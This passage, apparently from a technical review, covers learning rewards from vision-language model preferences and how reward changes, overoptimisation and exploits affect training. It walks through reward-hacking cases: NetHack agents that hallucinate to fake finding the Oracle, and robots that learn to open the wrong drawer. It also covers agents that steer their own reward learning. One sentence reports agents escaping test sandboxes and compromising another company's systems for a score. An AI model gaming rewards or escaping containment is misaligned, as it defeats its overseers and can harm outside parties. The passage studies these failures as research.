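Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels that passed the last filter, s is the standard deviation of the −ln P values, and α is a constant of at most 0.5. The factor β_t shrinks over time, so the filter starts lenient and becomes stricter.

On five MetaWorld tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched or beat PEBBLE with 2,000. PEBBLE is an established method that learns only from human preferences. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' labelers, 1,000 labels would take about an hour. When people labelled randomly chosen pairs instead of uncertain ones, PrefVLM still beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels but did worse than the full version. Adapting the annotator on one task also helped with a related one. For example, after learning to close a window, PrefVLM needed only 500 human labels to match PEBBLE with 2,000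 at opening one.

The filter failed when Ghosh and colleagues used it without any human labels. The reward model had learned from the annotator's mistakes, so using it to check the annotator's labels made the errors worse. This is good evidence that a system can't remove a shared bias just by checking its labels against each other. However, PrefVLM's similarity scores are probably noisier than answers from a model like Gemini, so a better annotator might need fewer human corrections.

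A similar check should suit learning the reward in advance, though Ghosh and colleagues didn't test that. A person could correct the suspicious labels before any agent trained on them, so they wouldn't need to be available during the run.

### Training the annotator itself

PrefVLM also uses the human labels to train two small layers on top of its vision-language model, which serves as the annotator. With this training alone, success on the task rose at first and then fell. The human labels described the behaviour of an early, unskilled policy, and the annotator labelled the agent's later behaviour poorly. An online system's annotator can therefore be out of date even while the system collects fresh labels. Ghosh and colleagues fixed this by also training the annotator to predict which action had led from one image to the next. This extra training needs no labels, so it can continue as the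 agent's behaviour changes.

The roughly 100 captioned images that improved PaliGemma on the sweeping task corrected a different fault, because they taught it what the images showed rather than which image was better. Before this training, its perplexity on captions for the task was 16.03. The training only slightly reduced its scores on general tests of image understanding and raised its score on a test about diagrams. When Klissarov and colleagues instead trained PaliGemma to choose the robot's actions by imitating an expert, they could not significantly improve it at the task without erasing its earlier knowledge.

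GPT-4o wrote the captions, so this remedy requires a stronger model that can already interpret the images, and it can pass on that model's mistakes. In the study, agents trained on the language models' preferences averaged 89.9 across the four settings, against 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards, but the MetaWorld result used PaliGemma after this extra training.

Retraining an annotator is simplest when the reward is learned in advance, because the improved model can label all the stored pairs again before the agent starts. When the reward is learned online, labels from the old and new versions of the annotator end up in the same data set. PrefVLM keeps its old labels but runs the filter again whenever it updates the reward model, so it can reject or reverse a label it accepted earlier.

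## Whether training stays stable when the reward keeps changing

An online system can correct its reward model as new labels arrive, but each correction changes the reward that the agent has been learning from. Behaviour that used to earn a high reward may now earn little. Researchers call such a reward non-stationary, and many expect it to make training less stable. The size of this effect depends largely on what the agent keeps from before the change.

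### Old values and old experience

Most of these agents train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the value of each situation, meaning the discounted total of future rewards. In off-policy learning, the agent also keeps a replay buffer, a store of steps that earlier versions of its policy took. The training algorithm repeatedly draws a stored step and moves the critic's estimate towards the target

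$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

where r is the stored reward, s' is the situation that followed, V is the critic's current estimate and γ is the discount factor. After a change in the reward model, both r and V can be out of date.

First, the stored reward r can be out of date. Suppose opening a door earned 2 under the old reward model and earns 0.5 under the new one, and 90% of the door openings in the buffer still have the old reward. The critic fits the average, 1.85, so the agent keeps overvaluing doors until the old steps leave the buffer. That can take a long time, since a buffer of 200,000 steps would hold rewards from fifty versions of the model if a new one arrived every 4,000 steps.

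V takes time to correct even if every stored reward is right. Suppose the reward was 1 at every step and is now 0. With γ = 0.99, the correct value drops from 100 to 0, but the critic still estimates 100. Its next target is therefore 0.99 × 100, or 99, and the one after that is about 98. If every update covers every situation, it takes 69 updates to halve the error and about 460 to reduce it to 1.

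Even with a fixed reward, the critic has to keep adjusting as the policy improves, because the value of a situation depends on what the agent will do next. A changing reward gives the critic a second change to track, and the practical question is whether the reward changes too fast for the critic to keep up.

### An offset that comparisons leave open

Some of this change in the rewards is unrelated to better labels. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so a refit can shift them all by 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that shift raises the value of continuing indefinitely by 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Two successive versions of a reward model could make the same predictions for every comparison and still give the critic targets that are 100 apart.

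If episodes can end early, the offset also changes which behaviour is best:

| Behaviour | Value at first | After adding 1 to every step | After subtracting 1 from every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task now, for a reward of 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Die now, for a reward of −5 | −5 | −4 | −6 |
| Carry on indefinitely, for 0 per step | 0 | 100 | −100 |

At first, the agent does best by finishing. After the addition, it does better by never finishing, and after the subtraction, even dying is better than carrying on. When every episode has the same length, as in many simulated robot tasks, the offset adds the same total to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same, though the critic still has to relearn its estimates.

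A reward learned in advance also has an arbitrary offset, but the designer can set it once. When the reward is learned online, the offset can drift at every refit, so ONI-ranking normalises its rewards with a running mean and standard deviation. ONI-ranking needs some protection of this kind because NetHack games can end at any moment. ONI also divides the reward for a message by the cube of its episodic count. An offset of 1 on a message therefore adds at most about 1.2 over a whole game, so it can't become a large bonus for staying alive.

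ONI-classification and ONI-retrieval mostly avoid the problem because their yes-or-no labels set the absolute level of the reward as well as the ranking of events. The classifier's output can also drift without changing the reward, as long as it stays on the same side of the threshold.

Robotics systems often bound the reward model's output instead. RL-VLM-F passes it through a tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. This stops the rewards from spreading ever further apart when the annotator is perfectly consistent. But the rewards for two single images can then differ by at most 2, so the model can never predict a preference with a probability above about 0.88. The bound also limits the offset but doesn't hold it constant. If the average reward drifted from −0.5 to 0.5, long-run values would still move by 100.

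Another option is to reward the agent for changes in the learned number, a method called potential-based shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses this method with a vision-language model's preferences. Adding 1 to the learned number then shifts long-run values by only 1.

### PEBBLE's alternating loop

Christiano and colleagues handled the changing reward with on-policy algorithms, which train on experience that the current policy has just gathered and then discard it. Old rewards disappear with the old experience, but the agent needs far more steps. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps the old experience, because a method that learns from fewer steps also needs less human feedback. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random as well as earning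 reward.

PEBBLE begins with exploration and no labels at all. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person shown two clips of twitching has little to judge. For the first 10,000 steps the agent therefore earns

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where s^(k) is the k-th nearest neighbour of state s among the states in the buffer. A state far from anything the agent has done before earns more, so the agent learns to move in varied ways. After that, the system repeats three steps:

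1. It selects pairs of short clips from the agent's experience, collects preferences and fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. It uses the new reward model to recalculate the reward of every step in the replay buffer.
3. It trains the policy and critic on the buffer while the agent gathers more experience, until the next batch of labels is due.

The second step, relabelling, directly addresses the fifty-versions problem. It also lets the agent reuse experience from the exploration phase, whose original rewards were unrelated to the task.

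Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk from 1,400 preferences. Over ten runs, agents with relabelling did significantly better than agents without it, and adding the exploration phase improved them further. This is direct evidence that out-of-date rewards in stored experience harm learning, although the ablation covers only one task.

This comparison is weaker evidence about changing rewards in general, because the reward kept changing in both conditions. The paper also compares PEBBLE with SAC trained on the true reward, which never changed. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE reached the same performance with 1,400 preferences. The preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, so the two agents had the same goal. Any instability that remained after PEBBLE relabelled its buffer didn't noticeably lower its final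 performance on these tasks.

An on-policy agent built on Christiano and colleagues' method didn't match the same agent trained on the true reward on the same tasks, even with up to 2,100 preferences. PEBBLE also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers from a person, compared with the 900 that Christiano and colleagues used. On-policy learning may handle a changing reward better, but here that advantage didn't make up for discarding past experience.

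Relabelling doesn't change the critic's own estimates, so they still have to catch up as described above. As extra precautions in their 2026 robot experiments, Katkuri and colleagues reset the critics once after the exploration phase, limited the size of the value targets and gradients, and used a loss that is less sensitive to large errors. They didn't test these measures separately, so the experiments don't show which of them, if any, the system needs.

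Relabelling also takes computation when the reward model reads images. Katkuri and colleagues refit the reward model every 500 steps and keep up to 100,000 images. If they relabel all the stored images after each refit, a run of 100,000 steps requires about 10 million evaluations of the reward model, or about 100 per robot step.

### RL-VLM-F puts a vision-language model in the loop

RL-VLM-F keeps PEBBLE's training loop, including the exploration and relabelling, but replaces the human labeller with a vision-language model. The model compares single images instead of clips. This suits tasks where one image shows the agent's progress, but it loses some information, since Lee and colleagues found that longer clips produced better rewards than single steps.

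The model receives two prompts for each pair of images. The first shows both images and asks what each contains and whether one achieves the goal better than the other. The second repeats these questions with the model's answers, then asks for a 0 if the first image is better, a 1 if the second is, or a −1 if there is no difference or the text doesn't make clear which is better. Only the description of the goal changes between tasks, such as "to move the soccer ball into the goal" for the soccer task.

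The reward model learns from images, while the policy receives the measured positions of the robot and the objects. A batch of labels arrives at regular intervals until the system reaches a limit. The last column below follows from the other three:

| Task | Pairs per batch | Steps between batches | Limit on pairs | Batches before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, push a ball into a goal, or sweep a cube into a hole | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
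| Balance a pole on a cart | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Straighten a rope, or move a glass of water without spilling | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 120 |
| Fold a cloth diagonally | 50 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |

Wang and colleagues compared RL-VLM-F with several other ways of getting a reward from a description of the goal. Two measured the similarity between an image and the description, one with CLIP and the other with BLIP-2. A third, RoboCLIP, compared a video of the whole attempt with the description, and the researchers ran it only on the drawer, ball and cube tasks. A fourth asked the vision-language model to score each image from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model on the scores. The researchers also ran RL-VLM-F's training loop with preferences from the true reward, as an upper reference.

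Averaged over five runs, RL-VLM-F did better than all four alternatives on every task they attempted. It at least matched the version trained on true preferences on every task except the cloth task, and on most tasks it did as well as an agent trained directly on the true reward.

The rewards from CLIP and BLIP-2 stay the same throughout training, but agents trained on them could solve only the pole task. The changing reward led to much better policies even though it changed up to several hundred times, presumably because it described the goal better.

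Katkuri and colleagues' later rerun of RL-VLM-F is harder to interpret. RL-VLM-F did well at opening a drawer, but far worse than agents with the fixed true reward at closing a door and pressing a button. On the door task, its five runs ended at 45%, 40%, 0%, 15% and 95%, while all five runs with the true reward ended at 100%.

An unstable loop could produce results like these, but so could wrong labels or too few of them. The rerun didn't include a version with true preferences on the same schedule, which would have separated the effect of the changing reward from that of the annotator's mistakes. A wide spread between runs doesn't prove instability either, because runs varied even with the fixed true reward. On the drawer task, one of those five runs finished at 45%, while the other four reached at least 90%.

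### ONI discards its old experience

ONI needs no relabelling because it trains with an asynchronous version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. The learner goes through each batch of 4,096 steps only once. The games produce a new batch in about a seventh of a second, and a two-billion-step run contains roughly 490,000 batches, so a reward calculated with an old version of the reward model can hardly stay in the training data for long.

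This would be wasteful for a robot, but simulated NetHack is fast enough to make it practical. The critic's estimates still reflect earlier rewards, but it has many batches to adjust. After the start-up period, ONI updates its reward model continuously, so each change is probably small. Zheng and colleagues also train the ranking model at a tenth of the classifier's learning rate. They don't explain why, but a critic would adjust more easily to a reward that changes more slowly.

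ONI-classification matched Motif, whose reward model is frozen, on three of the four NetHack tasks. Changing the reward during training therefore probably did little harm on those tasks, though several other differences between the systems could be hiding a smaller effect. ONI-ranking failed without repeated captions, more plausibly because common captions were in short supply than because training was unstable, since the reward was also changing in the version that succeeded.

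### Reward and policy as a two-level problem

The practical systems update the reward model as if its training data were simply given, although those data depend on the policy and therefore on the current reward. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put this dependence into the mathematics. They write the problem on two levels, with ν for the reward model's parameters and θ for the policy's:

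$$\max_{\nu}\; G\big(\nu, \theta^*(\nu)\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_{\theta} V(\nu, \theta)$$

The lower level finds the best policy θ* for a given reward. The upper level measures, with G, how well the reward model predicts preferences between pieces of behaviour that this policy produces. To improve G, the algorithm has to know how the best policy would shift if the reward changed slightly. Differentiating the condition that the policy is optimal gives

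$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\nu} = -\,\nabla^2_{\nu\theta} V \,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta} V\big)^{-1}$$

As a check, take V = νθ − θ²/2. The best policy is θ = ν, and the formula correctly gives −1 × (−1) = 1. For a neural network, the second factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. A policy with 100,000 parameters has a Hessian with ten billion entries.

PEBBLE and RL-VLM-F leave this term out. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that they therefore optimise the wrong objective and lose performance. They prove that their own algorithm, A-PARL, satisfies

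$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \nabla_\nu G(\nu_t, \theta^*(\nu_t)) \big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{T}$$

for some constant C after T updates of the reward. The average squared gradient shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the reward model no longer improve G. That rules out endless cycling under the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't guarantee that the reward is correct, or even that it is the best one available, because a gradient can also be zero at a poor local solution.

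Deep networks don't meet those assumptions:

| What the proof assumes | Whether deep networks satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The reward is bounded and changes at a limited rate with its parameters | Partly. A tanh output is bounded, but the raw output of ONI's ranking model is not |
| The policy's second derivatives change smoothly | Often not. ONI's policy uses exponential linear units, whose second derivative jumps at zero |
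| Each reward has a single best setting of the policy's parameters, with no flat directions | No. Swapping two hidden units gives the same policy with different parameters |
| The algorithm knows the exact gradients and Hessians | No. A real system estimates them from samples |

Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that a unique best policy requires a simple table of actions or a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. But even with a plain softmax policy, adding the same number to every action's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so different sets of scores can give the same policy. The proof would need some way to pick one set.

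The proof's error bound also relies on the policy coming close to the optimum for each reward before the next reward update, and the form of the bound implies more policy training in each successive round. ONI updates the policy and the reward together, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The objective G can also favour a reward that leads the agent to gamble. Suppose an agent can either do a task reliably or take a gamble that visibly succeeds half the time. If it always succeeds in the same way, its attempts look alike, so every label is random and the best possible score is ln ½, or −0.69 per pair. If it gambles, half the pairs contain one success and one failure. A good reward model predicts the labels of those pairs almost perfectly, so the score rises to about −0.35. No pair ever compares the gamble with the reliable method. The framework allows an extra term that restrains the reward's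 parameters and might counteract the advantage of gambling, but the convergence proof doesn't rule the problem out.

In experiments on a simulated walking task and two robot-arm tasks, A-PARL performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods. After 500,000 steps, its agent could open a door, while PEBBLE's was stuck. The experiments used five runs each and simulated preferences. They suggest that modelling the link between reward and data can help, but they compare whole algorithms, so they don't establish that PEBBLE's training was unstable.

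### How often to update the reward

If a changing reward causes trouble, updating it less often should help, at least until the labels become too old. The existing systems differ a great deal in this respect:

| System | Time between reward updates | New labels per update | Older experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, robot-arm tasks | 4,000 steps | 40 pairs | Relabelled |
| Müller and Kudenko | 4,000 steps | 20 pairs | Relabelled |
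| Katkuri and colleagues | 500 steps | 4 pairs or rankings | Relabelled |
| Zheng and colleagues | Continuous after start-up | Whatever has arrived | Discarded |

Katkuri and colleagues used four labelled pairs every 500 steps, or 32 every 4,000, close to the 40 in the original RL-VLM-F. They updated the reward eight times as often, and their agents still learned to open the drawer, so frequent updates evidently don't prevent learning. But the two studies used different vision-language models and training settings, so we can't tell from their success rates whether frequent updates made learning harder.

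Within each study, the experiments vary the number of labels but not the timing. On the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues reduced the feedback per update from four rankings of three images to one. Success fell from 74% to 49% with the Plackett–Luce loss, and from 83% to 55% when they split the rankings into pairs. The reward model was refitted just as often with one ranking as with four. One ranking may contain too little information, or a model fitted to so few labels may change too erratically between updates.

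Müller and Kudenko tried batches of 5, 10, 20 and 40 pairs on four robot-arm tasks. Batches of five did worst on every task, and the other three sizes did about equally well. On two of the tasks, their vision-language model was no more accurate than guessing, so extra labels can't have added much information about the goal. More labels may have helped there by making the reward less erratic, which would be indirect evidence of instability, although some of the labels may still have been useful.

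The same paper suggests that frequent changes in the shaped reward "may hinder convergence", and proposes designing agents that account for them. The suggestion is untested, since the experiments include no run with slower updates. A theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies even while the potential changes, but it doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds them.

Rezaei and colleagues extended their rubric while training a language model. The policy did better than with a fixed rubric, so it could evidently follow the changes, but that comparison doesn't show how fast the rubric should change.

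A direct test would hold the total number of labels constant and vary only their timing. With Katkuri and colleagues' budget of 728 pairs, for example, one group of agents could receive 4 pairs every 500 steps, a second 16 every 2,000, and a third 64 every 8,000. Taking the preferences from the true reward would remove the annotator's errors. If the third group learned more steadily, frequent reward changes would be the likely cause of the instability, while better results in the first group would mean that fresh labels matter more than a steady reward.

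## How agents exploit fixed and changing rewards

An agent can train smoothly and still learn to collect its reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Motif's agents did this in the oracle task. The environment recorded a success in about 30% of their games, although the agents almost never left the dungeon's first level and the Oracle is at least four levels below it.

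### The hallucinated oracle

The environment checks for success by looking at the map. If the Oracle's symbol is in a cell next to the agent's, the task is complete. But a hallucinating character in NetHack sees monsters as random creatures from elsewhere in the game, and the check doesn't allow for this. Klissarov and colleagues describe how their agents took advantage of it:

1. The agent stays near the start and survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
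2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse.
3. It then looks for another monster and stays close to it without fighting, even if the monster attacks.
4. The monster's appearance keeps changing. If it looks like the Oracle before the hallucination wears off or the agent dies, the agent gets the task's reward.

Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. With only the task's reward, an agent never gets a first success to learn from. An agent with only Motif's reward learns to survive and fight, but has no reason to stand peacefully beside a monster that is hitting it. With both rewards, the agent lives long enough to find the trick by chance, and the task's reward then gives it a reason to repeat the trick. After weighting, one success brings a reward of 500, far more than any message does.

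Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. Two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises their sum. The name describes the behaviour well, but it could suggest that both rewards were sound, and the task's reward was not. Its check was faulty from the start, and agents trained on it alone looked harmless only because they were too weak to pass it even once. Motif's reward supplied the missing competence. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, report a similar explanation from the Motif researchers, who suspected that their reward had created a more powerful search and so exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. (This account gives a success rate of 40%, where the Motif paper has about 30%.)

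On the oracle task, agents trained with a reworded prompt did not use the hack and instead went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. The faulty check was still there, but the new wording changed the learned reward just enough for the agent to settle on a different solution. The reworded prompt meant nearly the same as the default, and performance on the score task did not differ significantly between the two, so the score task could not have shown which wording would lead to the hack.

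Klissarov and colleagues also corrected the check to count a success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Motif with both rewards could still solve this version, but less often. In their later work on MaestroMotif, they dropped the task and instead measured whether agents reached the level where the Oracle is found.

Zheng and colleagues kept the original success check, so Motif's lead over ONI on this task shouldn't count as evidence for either approach. Recording the dungeon level of each success would separate real visits from hallucinated ones, since a success on the first level can't be a real visit.

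The case also has little bearing on whether to freeze the learned reward, because the language model's labels don't affect the task's check. In ONI-retrieval and ONI-classification, rewards are never negative, so even if ONI's annotator had labelled every caption involved in the trick as unhelpful, the agent would have lost at most 0.5 for the first appearance of each caption and kept the 500.

### How optimisation finds overestimates

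Agents can hack a learned reward as well. Any reward model rates some events too high and others too low. These errors might cancel out over a fixed set of events, but an agent trained on the reward seeks out the events the model rates highest, which are more likely to be overestimated.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system produces outputs A and B 49% of the time each, and output C 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward also depends on an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of, so it scores the three outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It correctly ranks A above B, and these two make up 98% of the outputs, so the reward model looks sound in an ordinary test.

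Designers often limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices. If each unit of divergence costs τ, the best policy is

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\tau}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and r(z) is the learned reward for output z. A smaller τ means stronger optimisation. Applied to the example, the formula gives:

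| τ | Share of output C | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which raises the true value. Strong optimisation replaces A with C, which lowers the true value while the learned reward keeps rising.

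Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models and called it overoptimisation. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later declined. This also happens with newer kinds of reward. In a run from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions with a rubric as its reward. Its true score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the rubric score climbed to 72%.

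More labels delay the decline, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of the true values, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors. A law of this form closely fitted the experiments with language models. With p = 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to 500,000 raises the ceiling by only about 6%, which is at least consistent with how little Motif lost when its data shrank by the same factor.

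The theorem doesn't apply directly to Motif, which has no limit on KL divergence and trains its policy from scratch. The theorem also assumes that the designer chooses the comparisons without any information about the true values. An online system chooses them with a policy shaped by earlier labels, so the theorem doesn't rule out fresh labels doing better.

### Exploits that grow alongside success

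An agent can exploit a reward model even while its true score rises, so a designer watching that score would see no warning. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a frozen model that scores camera images against an instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the robot trained on a true signal of task completion instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer.

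Robometer had passed the usual test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Most failures in the test were easy to recognise because the attempts achieved little. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

The formula for the best policy shows why both outcomes grew. If an outcome k has share p_k and average reward r̄_k, and the average over all attempts is r̄, then under weak optimisation its share grows at a rate proportional to

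$$p_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

An exploit can spread without scoring higher than a success, because it only has to score above the agent's average, which is low early in training.

The designer can run this test before training because it needs only the scores of the starting policy's attempts. When two outcomes compete directly, the relevant average is over the attempts that an outcome can replace. On a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised that failure from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and did not raise it in the other two. They also repaired the frozen reward by scoring each attempt on images in which a renderer had put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points.

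This kind of test suits a reward learned in advance, since the designer can run it once on the finished reward model. An online reward model keeps changing during training, so a result from before training is weak evidence about the model an hour later.

### When fresh labels can correct an exploit

Online learning helps because the more often an agent exploits an event, the more likely the annotator is to see it and correct its reward. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback as a way to slow overoptimisation, with smaller gains in each round.

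How easily an overestimated reward can be corrected depends on what caused the error. If the reward model was extrapolating to an event that nobody had labelled, a few correct labels may be enough. If the annotator has already preferred the exploit to honest play in 100 comparisons, reversing the Bradley–Terry model's ranking takes more than 100 opposite answers on the same pair, which an annotator with a consistent bias will never give.

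The annotator also needs enough context to recognise the exploit. In the oracle case, killing a monster and eating its corpse are ordinary moves in NetHack, and standing next to a monster may produce no message. The exploit is recognisable only from the sequence of events, but ONI's annotator judges single captions or pairs of them. ONI-retrieval and ONI-classification also never relabel a caption, so an exploit built entirely from labelled captions would produce no new labels.

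Choosing carefully which pairs to label could help. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes an online baseline that trains several reward models on the same preferences, collects up to 200 attempts from the current policy in each round, and requests labels for the pairs on which the models disagree most. Disagreement is a reasonable sign that the existing labels don't determine which attempt is better. But the models can also share an error, and an exploit based on that error would never be selected for labelling.

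Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, search for errors more actively. One language model writes a response, and a second writes an alternative meant to make the reward models disagree about which is better. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, this produced more pairs on which the reward models' average prediction was wrong. Finding exploits doesn't strictly require an online system, because a designer could run such a search before freezing a reward as well as during training. The real agent may still find an exploit that the search missed.

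### An agent that influences what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, raised the opposite worry, that an agent whose actions affect which reward it learns may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn.

One example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The child knows that its mother will answer "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother to get 10 instead of 1. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking her is worse whichever reward is correct.

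Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would rule out such behaviour to different degrees. Let h be a complete history of what the agent did and saw, π its policy, and P(R | h) the probability that the process settles on reward function R after that history. The process is unriggable if the expected learned reward function,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy, and remains so from any point partway through a history. It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment μ, so that the agent's actions can reveal the reward but not change it:

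$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The reward for a white win and the reward for a black win each still have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

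Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid world, where each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and the father stood closer than the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct. An agent that hadn't asked anyone gave each reward half weight.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Type of process | What the agent learns to do | Value it expects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
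| Mother will answer banker, father doctor | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both will answer doctor | Riggable | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Both will give the same answer, but not which | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

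In the top row, the agent could have gone straight to the money for 9.9, but it took a detour to get an answer it already knew. In the next row, it avoided asking because the answer would have removed its claim to the banker reward.

The agent that trains on Motif's reward model cannot influence it, because the labels were complete before the agent took its first step. Armstrong and colleagues compare such an uninfluenceable reward to one written in an envelope an hour ago. They also show how to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, by using the reward that would have been learned if some default policy had acted instead. In NetHack, that would mean labelling another agent's games, which is roughly what Motif does. This approach brings back the problem of coverage.

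### Whether ONI's agents could steer their reward

ONI-retrieval is riggable by the formal definition. The caption "The door opens." stays unlabelled and worth 0 if the agent never opens a door, but may come to be worth 1 if it does. The cause is the default of 0 for unlabelled captions, not the annotator, which labels each caption using a fixed prompt and hardly any randomness, so its labels depend very little on the agent. If an unlabelled caption were instead worth its expected label, given everything known so far, labelling it would only reveal the annotator's fixed judgement.

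ONI-ranking gives an agent more opportunity to manipulate its reward, because it rewards an event only to the extent that the event's score exceeds the running average over the agent's experience. An agent that could plan around this would fill its time with low-scoring events to keep the average low.

But Armstrong and colleagues' agent knows how its reward is learned and chooses its policy with that in mind. ONI's training algorithm instead takes the rewards in each batch as given and makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely, without calculating how those actions will change the reward model.

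An ONI agent could accidentally influence its own later rewards, because labels can arrive while a game is still running. Each game advances about 60 steps a second, and the language model takes about nine seconds to label a batch of 100 captions, so an action could lead to a label that raises the agent's reward some 600 steps later in the same game. The agent could learn this as a strategy only if the pattern recurred. But ONI-retrieval and ONI-classification label each caption only once in a run, and in ONI-ranking a single game supplies about 1/480 of the experience behind the running average. Deliberate steering of the labels therefore seems very unlikely in ONI, and Zheng and colleagues report nothing that looks like it.

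An agent is more likely to miss useful labels because it doesn't explore than because it deliberately avoids asking for them. If it already earns reward from familiar captions, it gains nothing at first from an unlabelled one, so it may not look for more, and the useful label never arrives. The episodic count counteracts this by reducing the reward for familiar captions to almost nothing within a game.

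This reassurance depends on the policy being a small network with no knowledge of its own training, and it might not hold for a language model that plays the game itself and knows how the labels work. Formenti and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environments and compromised parts of the company Hugging Face's systems to get an evaluation score. The agents acted on the systems around their task, though the score wasn't a reward being learned online.

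### Paying for progress instead of events

Potential-based shaping limits the harm from errors in a learned reward, whether it is fixed or changing. It treats the learned number as a potential Φ and pays the agent only for changes in it. Over an episode of T steps, these payments cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

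If the potential of every final state is 0, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected total reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy for the task doesn't change. An overestimated state can still attract the agent for a while, but the agent loses that extra reward when it leaves.

Müller and Kudenko tested this in June 2026 with image preferences from two small vision-language models. They mapped the learned number to a range from 0 to 0.9 so that losing the potential at the end of an episode could never cancel the goal's reward of 1. For comparison, they added the same kind of learned reward directly to the task's reward, as in RL-VLM-F. Each result comes from five runs, and the table compares both methods with training on the task's reward alone.

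| Task | Accuracy of labels | Learned reward added directly | Used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75% | Better | Better |
| Turn on burner | 70% | Interfered with learning | Better |
| Flip light switch | 60% | Interfered with learning | Better |
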